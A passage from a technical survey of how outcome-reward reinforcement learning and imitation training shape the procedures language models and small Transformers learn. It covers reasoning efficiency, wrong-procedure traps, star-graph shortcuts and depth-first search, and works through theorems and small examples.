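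Two solutions that Ran-Milo and colleagues print in full raise a further doubt about the judge, GPT-5.1. In Qwen's solution to a depth-14 problem, the target is $x_{13}$, but the model starts from the given value $x_{10}=1$. It computes the other 14 variables once each, stopping three times to look up a missing value. In Llama's solution, the target is $x_3$, but the model traces back from $x_{15}$ and later from $x_{11}$. Both solutions are efficient, but neither begins by tracing back from the target, although a published solution to an integer problem does. GPT-5.1 may have applied its instructions loosely, or the solutions it judged may have differed from these two.

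The hardest problems are also poorly suited to detecting wasted work. With 15 variables and a depth of 14, the longest path passes through every variable, and the equations can be evaluated in only one order. A model can still waste tokens by repeating itself, but there are no irrelevant variables for it to compute.

The earlier integer task gives better evidence. In one published example, only 15 of the 30 variables are needed for the answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked whether solutions included any variable outside the path to the target. After training on problems with 1 to 14 steps, Qwen answered 98.9% of the test problems correctly, and none of the correct solutions included an unnecessary variable. This check does not depend on another model's judgment, but it too would miss repeated calculations. As with the one-layer models, the test used greedy decoding, so solutions with unnecessary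 steps could still be common when the model samples tokens.

It is unclear how much of this efficiency came from reinforcement learning, because Ran-Milo and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.1 judged the models' solutions before that training. Qwen and Llama had already learned to follow instructions and had probably seen many worked solutions to equations. They may have already tended to solve equations in this order but made too many mistakes to reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning would then have made an existing procedure more reliable instead of selecting it from several alternatives. GRPO also included a small penalty for moving away from the initial model, which favors any procedure the model already used.

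The training objective may also have favored short solutions directly. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens during training and 2,048 in the final tests. By a rough count, Qwen's printed solution has about 600 tokens, so a version that made every calculation twice would exceed the training limit and lose its reward. For problems of depth 1 or 2, the limit leaves room for hundreds of unnecessary tokens. If a model that initially wrote long solutions to those problems learned to write short ones, that would be much clearer evidence of an implicit bias.

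## When outcome reward settles on a wrong procedure

Training on final answers can leave a model with a procedure that works only half the time, even if it could carry out one that always works. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove this for a model that chooses among ready-made operations. They also give conditions under which training finds the right sequence of operations.

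### Choosing among ready-made operations

The model writes exactly $S$ tokens. At each step it picks an operation, which computes the next token from the text so far. Training changes only how often the model picks each operation at each step. Barzilai and colleagues base this setup on evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects and sharpens skills that a language model already has. The length is fixed, as in group composition, but here a wrong sequence can earn a reward often, while in group composition it almost never does.

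The probability of picking an operation depends only on the step number, not on the problem or the earlier tokens, though the operation itself can use both.

Suppose the task is to add 6 to a number in two steps, and the available operations are "add 3" and "double". The starting number is 2 or 5 with equal probability, and the checker tests only the final number.

| Operations | Result from 2 | Result from 5 |
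|---|---|---|
| add 3, add 3 | 8 (right) | 11 (right) |
| double, double | 8 (right) | 20 |
| add 3, double | 10 | 16 |
| double, add 3 | 7 | 13 |

Adding 3 twice always works. Doubling twice happens to work when starting from 2, and mixing the operations never works. Barzilai and colleagues use a more abstract example with the same pattern of success. Their checker also looks at the intermediate token, so it doesn't strictly give an outcome reward, but the arithmetic example shows that the argument holds without that check.

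### The task-advantage ratio

Let $A$ be the event that the model picks a certain operation at a certain step, and let $V=1$ mean that the rollout succeeds. Barzilai and colleagues define the task-advantage ratio as

$$\rho=\frac{P(V=1\mid A)}{P(V=1\mid \text{not }A)} .$$

Suppose the model picks "add 3" with probability 0.2 at each step. If it adds 3 first, it succeeds only by adding 3 again, which has probability 0.2. If it doubles first, it succeeds by doubling again (probability 0.8) if the starting number was 2 (probability 0.5). Its probability of success after doubling first is therefore 0.4, so the ratio for "add 3" is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

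Training uses REINFORCE on successful rollouts. A successful rollout that contains the operation at this step raises the operation's score in proportion to $1-P(A)$, and one that doesn't contain it lowers the score in proportion to $P(A)$. On average, the change is proportional to

$$P(A\mid V=1)-P(A).$$

The score therefore rises if the operation is more common among successful rollouts than among all rollouts. By Bayes' rule,

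$$P(A\mid V=1)=P(A)\,\frac{P(V=1\mid A)}{P(V=1)},$$

so this happens when success is more likely with the operation than overall. The overall success rate is an average of the rates with and without the operation, so the condition is the same as $\rho>1$. Written out in full, the average change is proportional to

$$P(A\mid V=1)\,\big(1-P(A)\big)\,\Big(1-\frac1\rho\Big).$$

In the example, "add 3" makes up 20% of first steps across all rollouts but only 11% of those in successful ones, so its score falls. A higher score always means a higher probability when there are two operations, but with three or more, an operation's probability can fall even as its score rises if another score rises faster.

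### Easy and hard compositions

The positive theorem assumes that the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$, for some positive $\alpha$, and that every other operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for every setting of the model that picks the correct operations at least as often as the initial model does. If $p_0$ is the smallest initial probability of a correct operation and $m=\min(\varepsilon,p_0)$, training reaches a success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with high probability after

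$$T=\left\lceil\frac{C\,(1+1/\alpha)\,S^2\log(S/m)}{m^2}\right\rceil$$

updates, where $C$ is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, the number of updates grows with the square of the length. The batch size in the theorem grows in the same way, so doubling the length multiplies the total number of successful rollouts by about 16.

In the easy case that Barzilai and colleagues describe, each wrong operation multiplies the chance of success by a factor $\lambda<1$. The ratio for the correct operation is then $1/\lambda$ at every step, however long the chain is. With $\lambda=0.5$, the ratio is 2.

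The theorem does not count failed rollouts, though. If the initial model picks the correct operation half the time and $\lambda=0.5$, each step multiplies the average success rate by 0.75. With 50 steps, the model needs about 1.8 million attempts to produce one success, so the quadratic bound is consistent with the earlier finding that training on long problems alone stalls.

Their hard case is again parity, where any wrong choice reduces the success rate to one half. In this version, the model goes through all $d$ bits in order and either includes each one in a running product or ignores it. With three bits and random choices, a correct first choice leads to a success rate of 62.5%, because the other two choices are both right a quarter of the time. A wrong first choice leads to 50%, so the ratio is 1.25. In general it is

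$$\rho=1+\frac{1}{2^{\,d-1}},$$

which is about 1.000002 for 20 bits. Barzilai and colleagues consider this kind of difficulty unlikely in typical reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely.

### How a poor start leads to the wrong procedure

In the arithmetic example, let $p$ be the probability of "add 3" at each step. Success has probability $p$ after "add 3" and $(1-p)/2$ after "double", so

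$$\rho_{\text{add 3}}=\frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which exceeds 1 only if $p>1/3$.

| Initial $p$ | Success after "add 3" | Success after "double" | Ratio for "add 3" | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 100% |

When the ratio is below one third, a correct first step looks harmful because the model will probably follow it with a wrong one. Training makes "add 3" rarer, which lowers the chance that another "add 3" follows, so the ratio keeps falling until the model always doubles. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for any step size in the limit of infinitely large batches, and their simulation with batches of 256 shows the same threshold.

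The reward during training does not show that the model is learning the wrong procedure. The overall success rate is $p^2+\tfrac12(1-p)^2$, which is 36% at $p=0.2$ and rises steadily to 50% as the model learns to double. To reach the correct procedure, the model would first have to pass through $p=1/3$, where the success rate is only 33%.

This result depends on how the trainer collects successful rollouts. As the paper describes the algorithm, the trainer keeps sampling rollouts for each problem until one succeeds. Each problem would then contribute equally, and from 5 the only successful sequence is "add 3" twice. At $p=0.2$, "add 3" would make up 53% of the operations in the training rollouts, so its probability would rise. With large batches, training would find the correct procedure whatever the initial $p$. In the proof, the trainer instead pools all rollouts and keeps the successful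 ones, 94% of which start from 2 when $p=0.2$. Ordinary REINFORCE weights problems the same way, so the negative result applies to it.

GRPO falls in between. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to the harder starting number. In the limit of large groups, this lowers the threshold in the example from $1/3$ to $1/4$, but a model that starts at 0.2 still learns to double.

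### Correct reasoning with an advantage

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that a correct chain of thought produces the right answer more often than an incorrect one, and prove that GRPO then gives correct chains a positive advantage on average and incorrect chains a negative one. They conclude that training makes correct chains more likely.

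The arithmetic example meets their assumption. At $p=0.2$, the correct chain always succeeds, while the other chains succeed 67% of the time from 2 and never from 5. Yet GRPO makes the correct chain less likely. A positive advantage for a whole chain isn't enough to make it more likely, because chains share steps. Each successful "double, double" makes "double" more likely at both steps, which reduces the probability of "add 3, add 3". At the start of training, doubling twice accounts for eight times as many successes as adding 3 twice. A model with a separate adjustable probability for each complete chain would not have this problem.

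Wen and colleagues found that correct reasoning becomes more common in language models after reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and used another model to check the reasoning. For every number of attempts up to 1,024, the trained version was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The failure in the example can happen under outcome reward, but it is not necessarily typical of models that start with strong skills.

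A model may also stop relying on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought in 40 tasks. This dependence fell during training in 19 of them and was close to zero at the end in 18. The paper attributes this to models being able to solve many of these tasks without a chain of thought. In such cases, rewarding the answer has little influence on the procedure the model writes down.

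### When the choice can depend on the problem

The trap in the arithmetic example exists because the model uses the same probabilities for both starting numbers. If the probabilities could depend on the starting number, the model would learn to add 3 twice from 5, since nothing else earns a reward there, but it might still learn to double twice from 2. It would then get every training problem right but could fail on a new number. For example, doubling 4 twice gives 16 instead of 10.

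*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) proves that some tasks have no such traps. Its model multiplies a list of elements in order and writes one token per element. The multiplication table can be any table in which each element appears exactly once in every row and column. The model has a separate rule for each combination of step number, current element and previously written token. If all lists are equally likely, changing one rule at a time can turn any deterministic set of rules into a perfect one without ever lowering the reward.

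This guarantee no longer holds if the model must use the same rules at every step or if neighboring elements in the list are correlated. Rubin and Ringel found traps in both cases. With correlated elements, about 12% of starting points led to a trap, but each trap affected a sizeable share of the lists.

Training can also fail without a trap, because many changes to the rule leave the reward unchanged, so the reward gives no direction for improvement. Rubin and Ringel often saw training with exact updates stall this way. A large bonus for keeping choices random helped. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on a curriculum of increasing length, with a five-element group as one of the tasks. On lists of eight elements, every run was at chance with a bonus coefficient of 0.1 or less, while five of eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy with a coefficient of 0.3. They warn that such a strong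 bonus would probably damage a pretrained model.

### Fixed length and efficiency

Every rollout in Barzilai and colleagues' model has the same number of steps, so their negative result is directly about correctness, not efficiency. But it refutes the general claim that outcome reward leads to the best available procedure. Proving that training finds an efficient procedure therefore requires further assumptions, such as the initial preference for forward steps in the two-chain result.

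A variant of the example shows that a slow procedure can win for the same reason. Suppose two procedures both work from every start, but the model must make two matching choices to carry out either one. One takes 4 moves and the other 16, and each move has a 1% risk of spoiling the answer. Carried out consistently, the short procedure succeeds 96% of the time and the long one 85%. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the short procedure each time, its ratio is

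$$\rho=\frac{0.96\,p}{0.85\,(1-p)},$$

which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above about 47%. A model that starts at 45% learns the slow procedure. Without any risk per move, the threshold would be 50%, so the advantage of being shorter shifts it only slightly.

A model that mixes the procedures fails here, so reward dips between them. On the two chains, a model that mixes forward and backward steps still reaches the end, but takes longer. If the risk per step stays the same, each small shift toward forward steps shortens the walk and raises the reward, so the model can move gradually from a wandering walk to a direct one.

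### Which correct paths survive

When several procedures are equally correct, policy gradient tends to keep only one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a task where the model receives a start and a target in a graph and writes a path between them. The model first learns to imitate random walks, then trains with policy gradient, receiving a reward for every valid path.

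Once a model makes no invalid moves, further training provably never decreases the expected KL divergence between its choices and an even spread over all valid next nodes. In an experiment with a 100-node graph, a one-layer Transformer reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and eventually produced only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as its paths became less varied.

In this theorem the average update to each score is zero, so the loss of variety comes from sampling noise. At a fork with two equally likely valid branches, a batch might take the left one six times out of ten, which makes left slightly more likely. The next batch may have the opposite effect. But the random changes become smaller as one branch becomes dominant, so the model then tends to keep favoring that branch.

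The noise persists at perfect accuracy because Wang and colleagues use a reward of 1 without a baseline. Under GRPO, a group in which every rollout is correct produces no update, so this drift would stop. While the model still makes mistakes, however, GRPO has a systematic tendency to concentrate on one solution. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that for two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the expected change in their log-probability ratio is

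$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ the number of rollouts in a group and $A^{+}$ the advantage of a correct rollout. The likelier solution gains, whatever its length. In their small experiments, training that began with equal probabilities still settled on one solution, chosen by chance.

This tendency could favor short procedures if they are more likely at the start of training. For the coin-tosser in the five-room corridor, the direct walk is the most common single rollout, with probability 1/8, but walks with detours together make up the other 7/8. Whether the direct walk gains probability depends on how the model's weights link these rollouts, as with the two-step chains above.

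A penalty for moving away from the initial model preserves more variety. Wang and colleagues prove that the choices that remain then have probabilities proportional to

$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{\,p_k/\lambda},$$

where $q_{\text{base}}(k)$ is the initial probability of next node $k$, $p_k$ is the chance that a path through it is valid, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. If two remaining nodes always lead to valid paths, they keep their initial ratio, even if one route is much longer. In the experiments, a stronger penalty kept more paths but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

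Q-learning, by contrast, trains the score of each next node to predict the reward that will follow. Wang and colleagues prove that it can keep every valid choice if it gets feedback on each step, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each move along a nonexistent edge. Training must also keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node. The score then converges to 1 for every neighbor from which the target is reachable, and to 0 or $-1$ for all other nodes. If only a complete valid path earns a reward, all next nodes other than the target end up with the same score, and accuracy in the experiment fell to almost zero.

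The score gaps under step-by-step feedback are small, so the model needs a low sampling temperature to pick the highest-scoring nodes reliably. If 3 of 100 nodes are valid and score 1 while the rest score 0, the model picks a valid node only 8% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 99.9% of the time at 0.1. Q-learning in this form also doesn't favor short paths, since neighbors two and ten steps from the target both score 1.

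## Learning graph paths by imitating examples

A model trained to imitate example paths may copy both the procedure and the path length of its examples, write shorter paths, or learn an easier rule that fits the examples but fails on new problems. All three outcomes occur in experiments on graphs, but only a preference for shorter paths is a bias toward efficiency.

Suppose a graph has vertices 1 to 5, with an edge from each vertex to every higher number. A path from 1 to 5 can visit or skip each of 2, 3 and 4, so there are eight paths, with 2.5 steps on average. If the examples include all eight equally often, a model that imitates them perfectly also averages 2.5 steps. A model biased toward short paths goes directly from 1 to 5 in one step. The rule "always move to the next number" is very easy but takes four steps.

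### Shorter paths than in the examples

Khona and colleagues trained Transformers on paths through a single fixed graph. Its vertices form a row, and each possible forward edge exists with a certain probability. A prompt names only a goal and a start, so the model has to learn the edges from the example paths. For each example, the researchers listed all paths between two vertices and picked one at random. They asked the trained model for paths between pairs of vertices that had not appeared in training. On average, the model's paths were shorter than the graph's paths between the same vertices.

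The training loss does not determine what the model should write for these new pairs, so the preference is an implicit bias in how the model generalizes. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable step, is unlikely to explain it. In the five-vertex graph, half of the eight paths from 1 go to 2 first, and half of the paths from 2 go on to 3. A perfect imitator decoded greedily would therefore take three or four steps, more than the average of 2.5.

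To find the mechanism, Khona and colleagues reduced the model to one attention layer with one head. It attended mainly to the goal and the current vertex. Its choices were close to those of a simple rule, which picks the vertex $k$ with the highest score

$$e_k^\top\,(v_{\text{goal}}+v_{\text{current}}),$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of vertex $k$, and $v_{\text{goal}}$ and $v_{\text{current}}$ are the value vectors of the goal and the current vertex. On 500 unseen pairs, this rule had an accuracy of 99.8% and the full model 99.6%. More than 75% of their paths were identical.

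The goal's part of the score, $e_k^\top v_{\text{goal}}$, fell by about 0.106 for each additional step in the average distance from $k$ to the goal. All else equal, a vertex three steps closer scores 0.32 higher. That makes it about 1.4 times as likely under sampling, and greedy decoding would always choose it.

This explains how the weights produce short paths, but not why training arrives at such weights. In the five-vertex graph, exact imitation would require the opposite pattern, with vertex 2 scoring higher than vertex 4 despite being farther from 5, because four paths lead from 2 to 5 and only one leads from 4 to 5. Khona and colleagues attribute the bias to pattern matching but do not derive it from the training process.

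A path can also be short because the model used an edge that isn't in the graph. Khona and colleagues call this a misstep, and a path that ends at the wrong vertex a planning failure. Missteps became rare early in training, and planning failures started to decline after about 200 updates. These trends and the one-layer model's 99.6% accuracy suggest that most of the short paths were valid. But the length comparison does not separate valid from invalid paths, so some of the difference could come from missteps.

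At higher sampling temperatures, the model produced a greater variety of paths, but more of them were invalid. In a variant with example routes in the prompt, it strongly tended to follow the first of two conflicting routes, so path length is not all that affects its choice.

### A shortcut on star-shaped graphs

The models of Khona and colleagues learn one graph by heart. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, put a new graph in every prompt. Each graph is a star, in which several arms of equal length leave the start and the goal lies at the end of one arm. For example, the arms could be

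$$5\to12\to40\to3\qquad\text{and}\qquad5\to27\to8\to61,$$

with 61 as the goal. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, then the start and the goal. The correct answer is 5, 27, 8, 61.

During imitation training, the model's input includes the correct earlier vertices of the answer. To predict the vertex after 27, the model only has to find the edge that starts at 27 and copy the other end, 8. This rule predicts every vertex except the first one after the start, because two edges leave the start vertex, 5. To choose between them, the model has to look ahead, most simply by tracing the edges back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

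Copying the next vertex is the correct procedure on the two chains, because the start determines the chain. On a star, copying doesn't determine which arm to take, so the model has to guess. With five arms of four vertices each, a model that guesses the arm and then copies edges gets 80% of the vertices right during training, but only 20% of complete paths right when it generates them itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two Transformers, one of them pretrained, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each run used up to 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different labels. The models fitted the training answers perfectly, presumably by memorizing the first vertex of each. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first vertex, the models nearly always followed that arm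 to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were stars with many arms, which were hard to train on. All arms are equally long, so path length does not contribute to this failure.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the later vertices stop contributing to training once the model can copy them. The loss on the first vertex alone then has to teach the model to look ahead, which is a hidden computation with several steps. Ten possible operations for each of five steps give 100,000 combinations. If a single wrong operation spoils the answer completely, a partly correct combination gives the model no signal about the right one. Under this assumption, they prove that learning takes exponential time, much as it does for parity when only the final answer is rewarded.

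Two changes to the training support their explanation:

- **Reversed answers.** The model writes the path from the goal to the start. Each vertex now has only one possible predecessor, so copying edges is enough. Even models trained from scratch learned the task.
- **Hidden answers.** The researchers replaced the earlier vertices of the answer with an uninformative token, so there was nothing to copy from. Most models could no longer fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, however, they learned the task and solved new problems. In one such case, accuracy rose first for the vertices near the goal, which suggests that the model learned to work backward.

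Later papers have taken up this explanation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats it as a hypothesis and points out that the failure occurs even with two arms of length five. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the model always continues from a correct beginning in training but from its own first vertex in use, so one wrong guess can lead to a series of errors. On a star, the whole path can be wrong even if the model copies every later step correctly.

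### Training data without shortcuts

If the first vertex gave too weak a signal, a model trained on that vertex alone should fail. Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers this way in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The model receives a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and must name only the next vertex on a path to the goal, so there are no later vertices to copy.

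The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, the number of steps that the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Saparov and colleagues compared three kinds of training graphs, using a six-layer model, up to 41 vertices per graph and 883 million examples in each case:

- **Random graphs.** Most have a lookahead of only one or two, so a rule that checks the nearest edges usually works. The trained model had low accuracy on problems with a lookahead of five, although a few had appeared in training.
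- **Stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms.** The model did reasonably well on the balanced graphs described next, but less well on random graphs.
- **Balanced graphs.** The researchers made all lookaheads up to 20 equally common and removed patterns that would make simple rules useful. The model was almost perfect on all three kinds of graphs.

The signal from the first vertex can therefore be enough. One likely reason is that the stars and the balanced graphs included short problems, on which a partly correct search already helps, so the model could learn gradually. Saparov and colleagues also used more than 4,000 times as many examples as Bachmann and Nagarajan, with a different optimizer and form of attention, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

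For each vertex, the trained model stores a set of vertices reachable from it. If vertex 1 can reach 3 and vertex 3 can reach 5, a layer can merge the two sets and record that 1 can reach 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so five layers are enough for 32 steps. The model had six layers and needed to search at most 20 steps. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, so it learned a correct search but not the fastest one. A faster search would not have lowered the loss, because the number of layers was fixed. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also worked on lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not on longer ones.

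This experiment does not test for a preference for short paths. When several paths led to the goal, the researchers chose one at random as the training answer, and in testing they accepted a vertex on any of them.

Learning became much harder on larger graphs. When eight-layer models were trained on 236 million examples from 14 random starting points, the share that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not help on graphs with 31 vertices. Having the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, and three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples for this version but more computation in total. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not lead to robust search, although they allow that a curriculum or much larger models might. Their models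 are tiny by current standards, with vectors of 16 numbers in most experiments, so applying this conclusion to current models is a long extrapolation.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain theoretically how the training graphs can determine whether a model learns a search or a shortcut. The model must determine which vertices are connected, without writing a path. They prove that a simplified Transformer with $L$ layers can do this for graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. The method is equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix, which records the edges. The $k$-th power counts the walks of $k$ steps between any two vertices.

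Training graphs within this limit push the weights toward the matrix method, while graphs beyond it push them toward a rule based on how many edges each vertex has. The model learns the correct method only when most of the training graphs are within the limit. In experiments, standard Transformers also learned the exact method when Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were too large. On the two chains, problems that are too long barely change the model, whereas here graphs that are too large lead it to learn a wrong rule.

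### Up the tree and back down

On a star graph, a model can find the right arm by tracing edges back from the goal, but the training examples never show this. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) analyzes training on examples that include the backward tracing. The model receives the shuffled edges of a tree, the tree's root and a goal at the end of a branch. The training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every vertex above the lowest level has two children.

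A tree of depth three has 15 vertices and 14 edges. Suppose the path from the root to the goal is $4\to9\to2\to7$. At each step down, the model would have to choose between two children. Each vertex has only one parent, so the path back up, $7\to2\to9\to4$, requires no choice.

One attention head can climb the tree. Each edge enters the model as a single vector with separate places for the parent and the child. The head compares the current vertex with the child in every edge and copies the edge that matches, which also contains the parent. If the match has score $\alpha$ and the other 15 entries have score zero, the right edge gets the share

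$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+15}$$

of the attention. This is 6% at $\alpha=0$, 91% at $\alpha=5$ and 99.9% at $\alpha=10$.

Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero weights finds this solution. The scores for matches keep growing, while those for mismatches stay small. The number of updates needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem size. The trained model also works on trees of other shapes and depths if their labels come from the same vocabulary. As in group composition, long paths do not make imitation training much harder.

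For the path from the root down to the goal, the examples show the climb first and then the way back:

$$7\to2,\quad 2\to9,\quad 9\to4,\quad 4\to9,\quad 9\to2,\quad 2\to7.$$

A path of $m$ edges thus takes $2m$ written steps. One layer is still enough, but it needs two attention heads. The first, a path head, finds the next step. On the way up it reads the edges in the prompt, and on the way down it reads the steps the model has already written. The second, a direction head, produces a marker for "up" or "down" and must switch the marker at the root.

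The direction head relies on two special entries in the prompt. The goal entry carries the marker "up" and the root entry carries "down". Each has an empty place for the parent, which adds one unit to its score. An entry gains another unit if its vertex is the current one. While the model is climbing, the head also adds $c$ for "up" and subtracts $c$ for "down". The scores after the first step are:

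| Entry | Marker | On the way up | At the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | up | $1+c$ | $1+c$ |
| Root | down | $1-c$ | $2-c$ |

"Up" leads by $2c$ on the way up, and "down" leads by $1-2c$ at the root. Both decisions are correct if $c$ is between 0 and 1/2 and the overall scale of the scores, $\mu$, is large.

Yang and colleagues divide the training of this head into three phases, where $N$ is the number of vertices in a training tree:

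1. While $e^\mu$ grows to about $\sqrt{2N}$, $c$ is at least 1/2. The head has learned to favor "up", but a larger scale alone would not make it switch at the root. Each example contains $m$ climbing steps and only one turn, which may be why the preference for "up" comes first.
2. While $e^\mu$ grows from $\sqrt{2N}$ to $N$, $c$ falls to about 1/4. The root entry now has a clear lead at the turn.
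3. From then on, $c$ stays between 0.24 and 0.26 and $\mu$ keeps growing, so both decisions become more certain.

The value 1/4 gives both decisions the same margin, 1/2. If one decision had a smaller margin, it would cause more errors and contribute more to the gradient. A linear classifier turns toward the maximum-margin direction for a similar reason.

The path head also has three phases. It must attend to the prompt's edges on the way up, but at the root it must attend to the last step the model wrote. Its bias toward the prompt's edges first falls and then rises early in training. Relative to the overall scale, this bias settles near 1/4, where the two cases have equal margins. For both heads, the last phase is the longest when the target loss $\varepsilon$ is small. The bound on its length grows as $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the target loss can take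 about 2.8 times as many updates.

In experiments, the losses approached zero on the training trees and on 1,024 test trees of varying depth, whose vertices had up to three children. The theorems assume exact gradients and fixed value matrices. The model also feeds its output vector directly back into its input, as with continuous thoughts.

A tree has only one direct path between any two vertices, so these results concern convergence to the demonstrated procedure and cannot reveal a preference for short paths. The examples are twice as long as the path, which makes the task manageable for one layer. Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues, in which deeper Transformers wrote the path from root to goal directly. Those networks traced the path back from the goal across their layers, so they wrote fewer steps but did more computation per token.

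### Why depth-first search benefits from a second layer

General graphs also have loops and dead ends, so a model that explores them has to keep track of where it has been. Ma and Sojoudi study how large a Transformer must be to carry out a depth-first search. They measure a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the length of its vectors times the number of bits per entry. For graphs with $N$ vertices and many edges, a single layer needs a size of at least order $N^2$, while with two layers, order $N\log N$ is enough. For $N=100$, these expressions are 10,000 and about 660, ignoring constants.

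A single layer has difficulty because the prompt splits each edge into separate tokens. The edge $3\to7$ appears as 3, then 7, then an edge marker. When the current vertex is 3, a single layer can find the token 3, but the token 7 does not yet encode that its edge starts at 3. With two layers, the first can copy each edge's source onto the token for its target, and the second can then find the targets whose source is 3.

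The lower bound comes from a communication problem. Alice has $M$ bits and sends one message to Bob, who must recover a single bit of his choice. Since Alice doesn't know which bit he will want, the message needs about $M$ bits. Ma and Sojoudi encode each bit in the target of one edge. Bob picks an edge and changes its source to a special query vertex, so the correct next step from that vertex reveals the bit. If a one-layer model could find this step, Alice could use as her message the sums that each attention head computes over her target tokens. The message's length is proportional to the layer's size, so the layer's size must be at least of order $M$. Each bit uses one edge, and a graph with $N$ vertices can have about $N^2$ edges.

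The bound is much weaker for sparse graphs, where each vertex has only a few edges. In that case $M$ is proportional to $N$, and the argument no longer shows an advantage for the second layer. The size measure also differs from the number of weights, since the matrices in the two-layer construction still have about $N^2$ entries. One layer is enough in the models of Yang and colleagues and on the two chains because each edge enters as a single unit that already joins its two vertices.

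In the two-layer construction, the second layer has a forward head and a backtracking head. The forward head adds a score $c_1$ for every vertex that an edge from the current vertex leads to, and subtracts the same amount for vertices already visited. The backtracking head gives a smaller score $c_2$ to the vertex from which the search first entered the current one. Suppose the edges are $1\to2$, $1\to3$ and $3\to4$, and the model searches from 1 for 4. With $c_1=2$ and $c_2=1$, one possible search is:

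| Trace so far | Positive scores | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 for vertex 2, 2 for vertex 3 | 2, chosen at random |
| 1, 2 | 1 for vertex 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 for vertex 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 for vertex 4, 1 for vertex 1 | 4 |

The search takes four moves, while the shortest path has two.

### What training on search traces produces

Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient flow can find this mechanism if the first layer already copies the sources. They also fix the value and output matrices, so training adjusts only where the two heads attend. All training examples use the same graph shape, a short chain leading to a hub with $K$ dead-end branches. The target is unreachable, so the correct trace visits every branch in turn and returns to the hub after each one. Every relabeling of the vertices appears equally often in the examples.

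The training loss cannot reach zero because all $K$ branches are equally good on the first visit to the hub, but each example shows only one choice. For $K=8$, a model that cannot tell the branches apart has a loss of at least $\ln 8!\approx10.6$ over the whole trace. Ma and Sojoudi therefore test with a separate loss that accepts any move a depth-first search allows.

As training time $t$ increases, the forward scores grow like $2\log t$ and the backtracking scores like $\log t$. The odds of moving to an unvisited vertex instead of going back therefore grow roughly in proportion to $t$. Where no unvisited vertex remains, the backtracking score still exceeds the others. For every graph with $N$ vertices and every valid trace, the test loss eventually falls at least as fast as

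$$t^{-(N-1)/N},$$

up to a constant. The slowest term comes from returning to the root of the search, a move that the training traces do not include.

In experiments with 16 vertices, the forward scores grew 1.99 and 2.00 times as fast as $\log t$, and the backtracking scores grew 0.997 times as fast. After a training time of about 40, the model chose correctly in nearly all situations on 300 random graphs, but the last errors disappeared only at about 20,000. These errors occurred at vertices with an edge back to the vertex the search had just come from, because both heads then add to the previous vertex's score.

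The proof also requires small initial weights, and in two of the four trained matrices, weights for matches between identical vertices must start slightly larger than weights for mismatches. If all weights start equal, the outcome depends on the value chosen for the activation function's derivative at zero. If that value is zero, the backtracking head never becomes active in exact arithmetic.

The trained model reproduces the search in the examples, including its detours. In the small search above, it is equally likely to try 2 or 3 first, so it averages three moves when two would be enough. A deeper network could detect that 3 leads to the target by using Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead construction, but their training proof covers only the two-layer model without look-ahead.

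## Response length in language models trained with outcome reward

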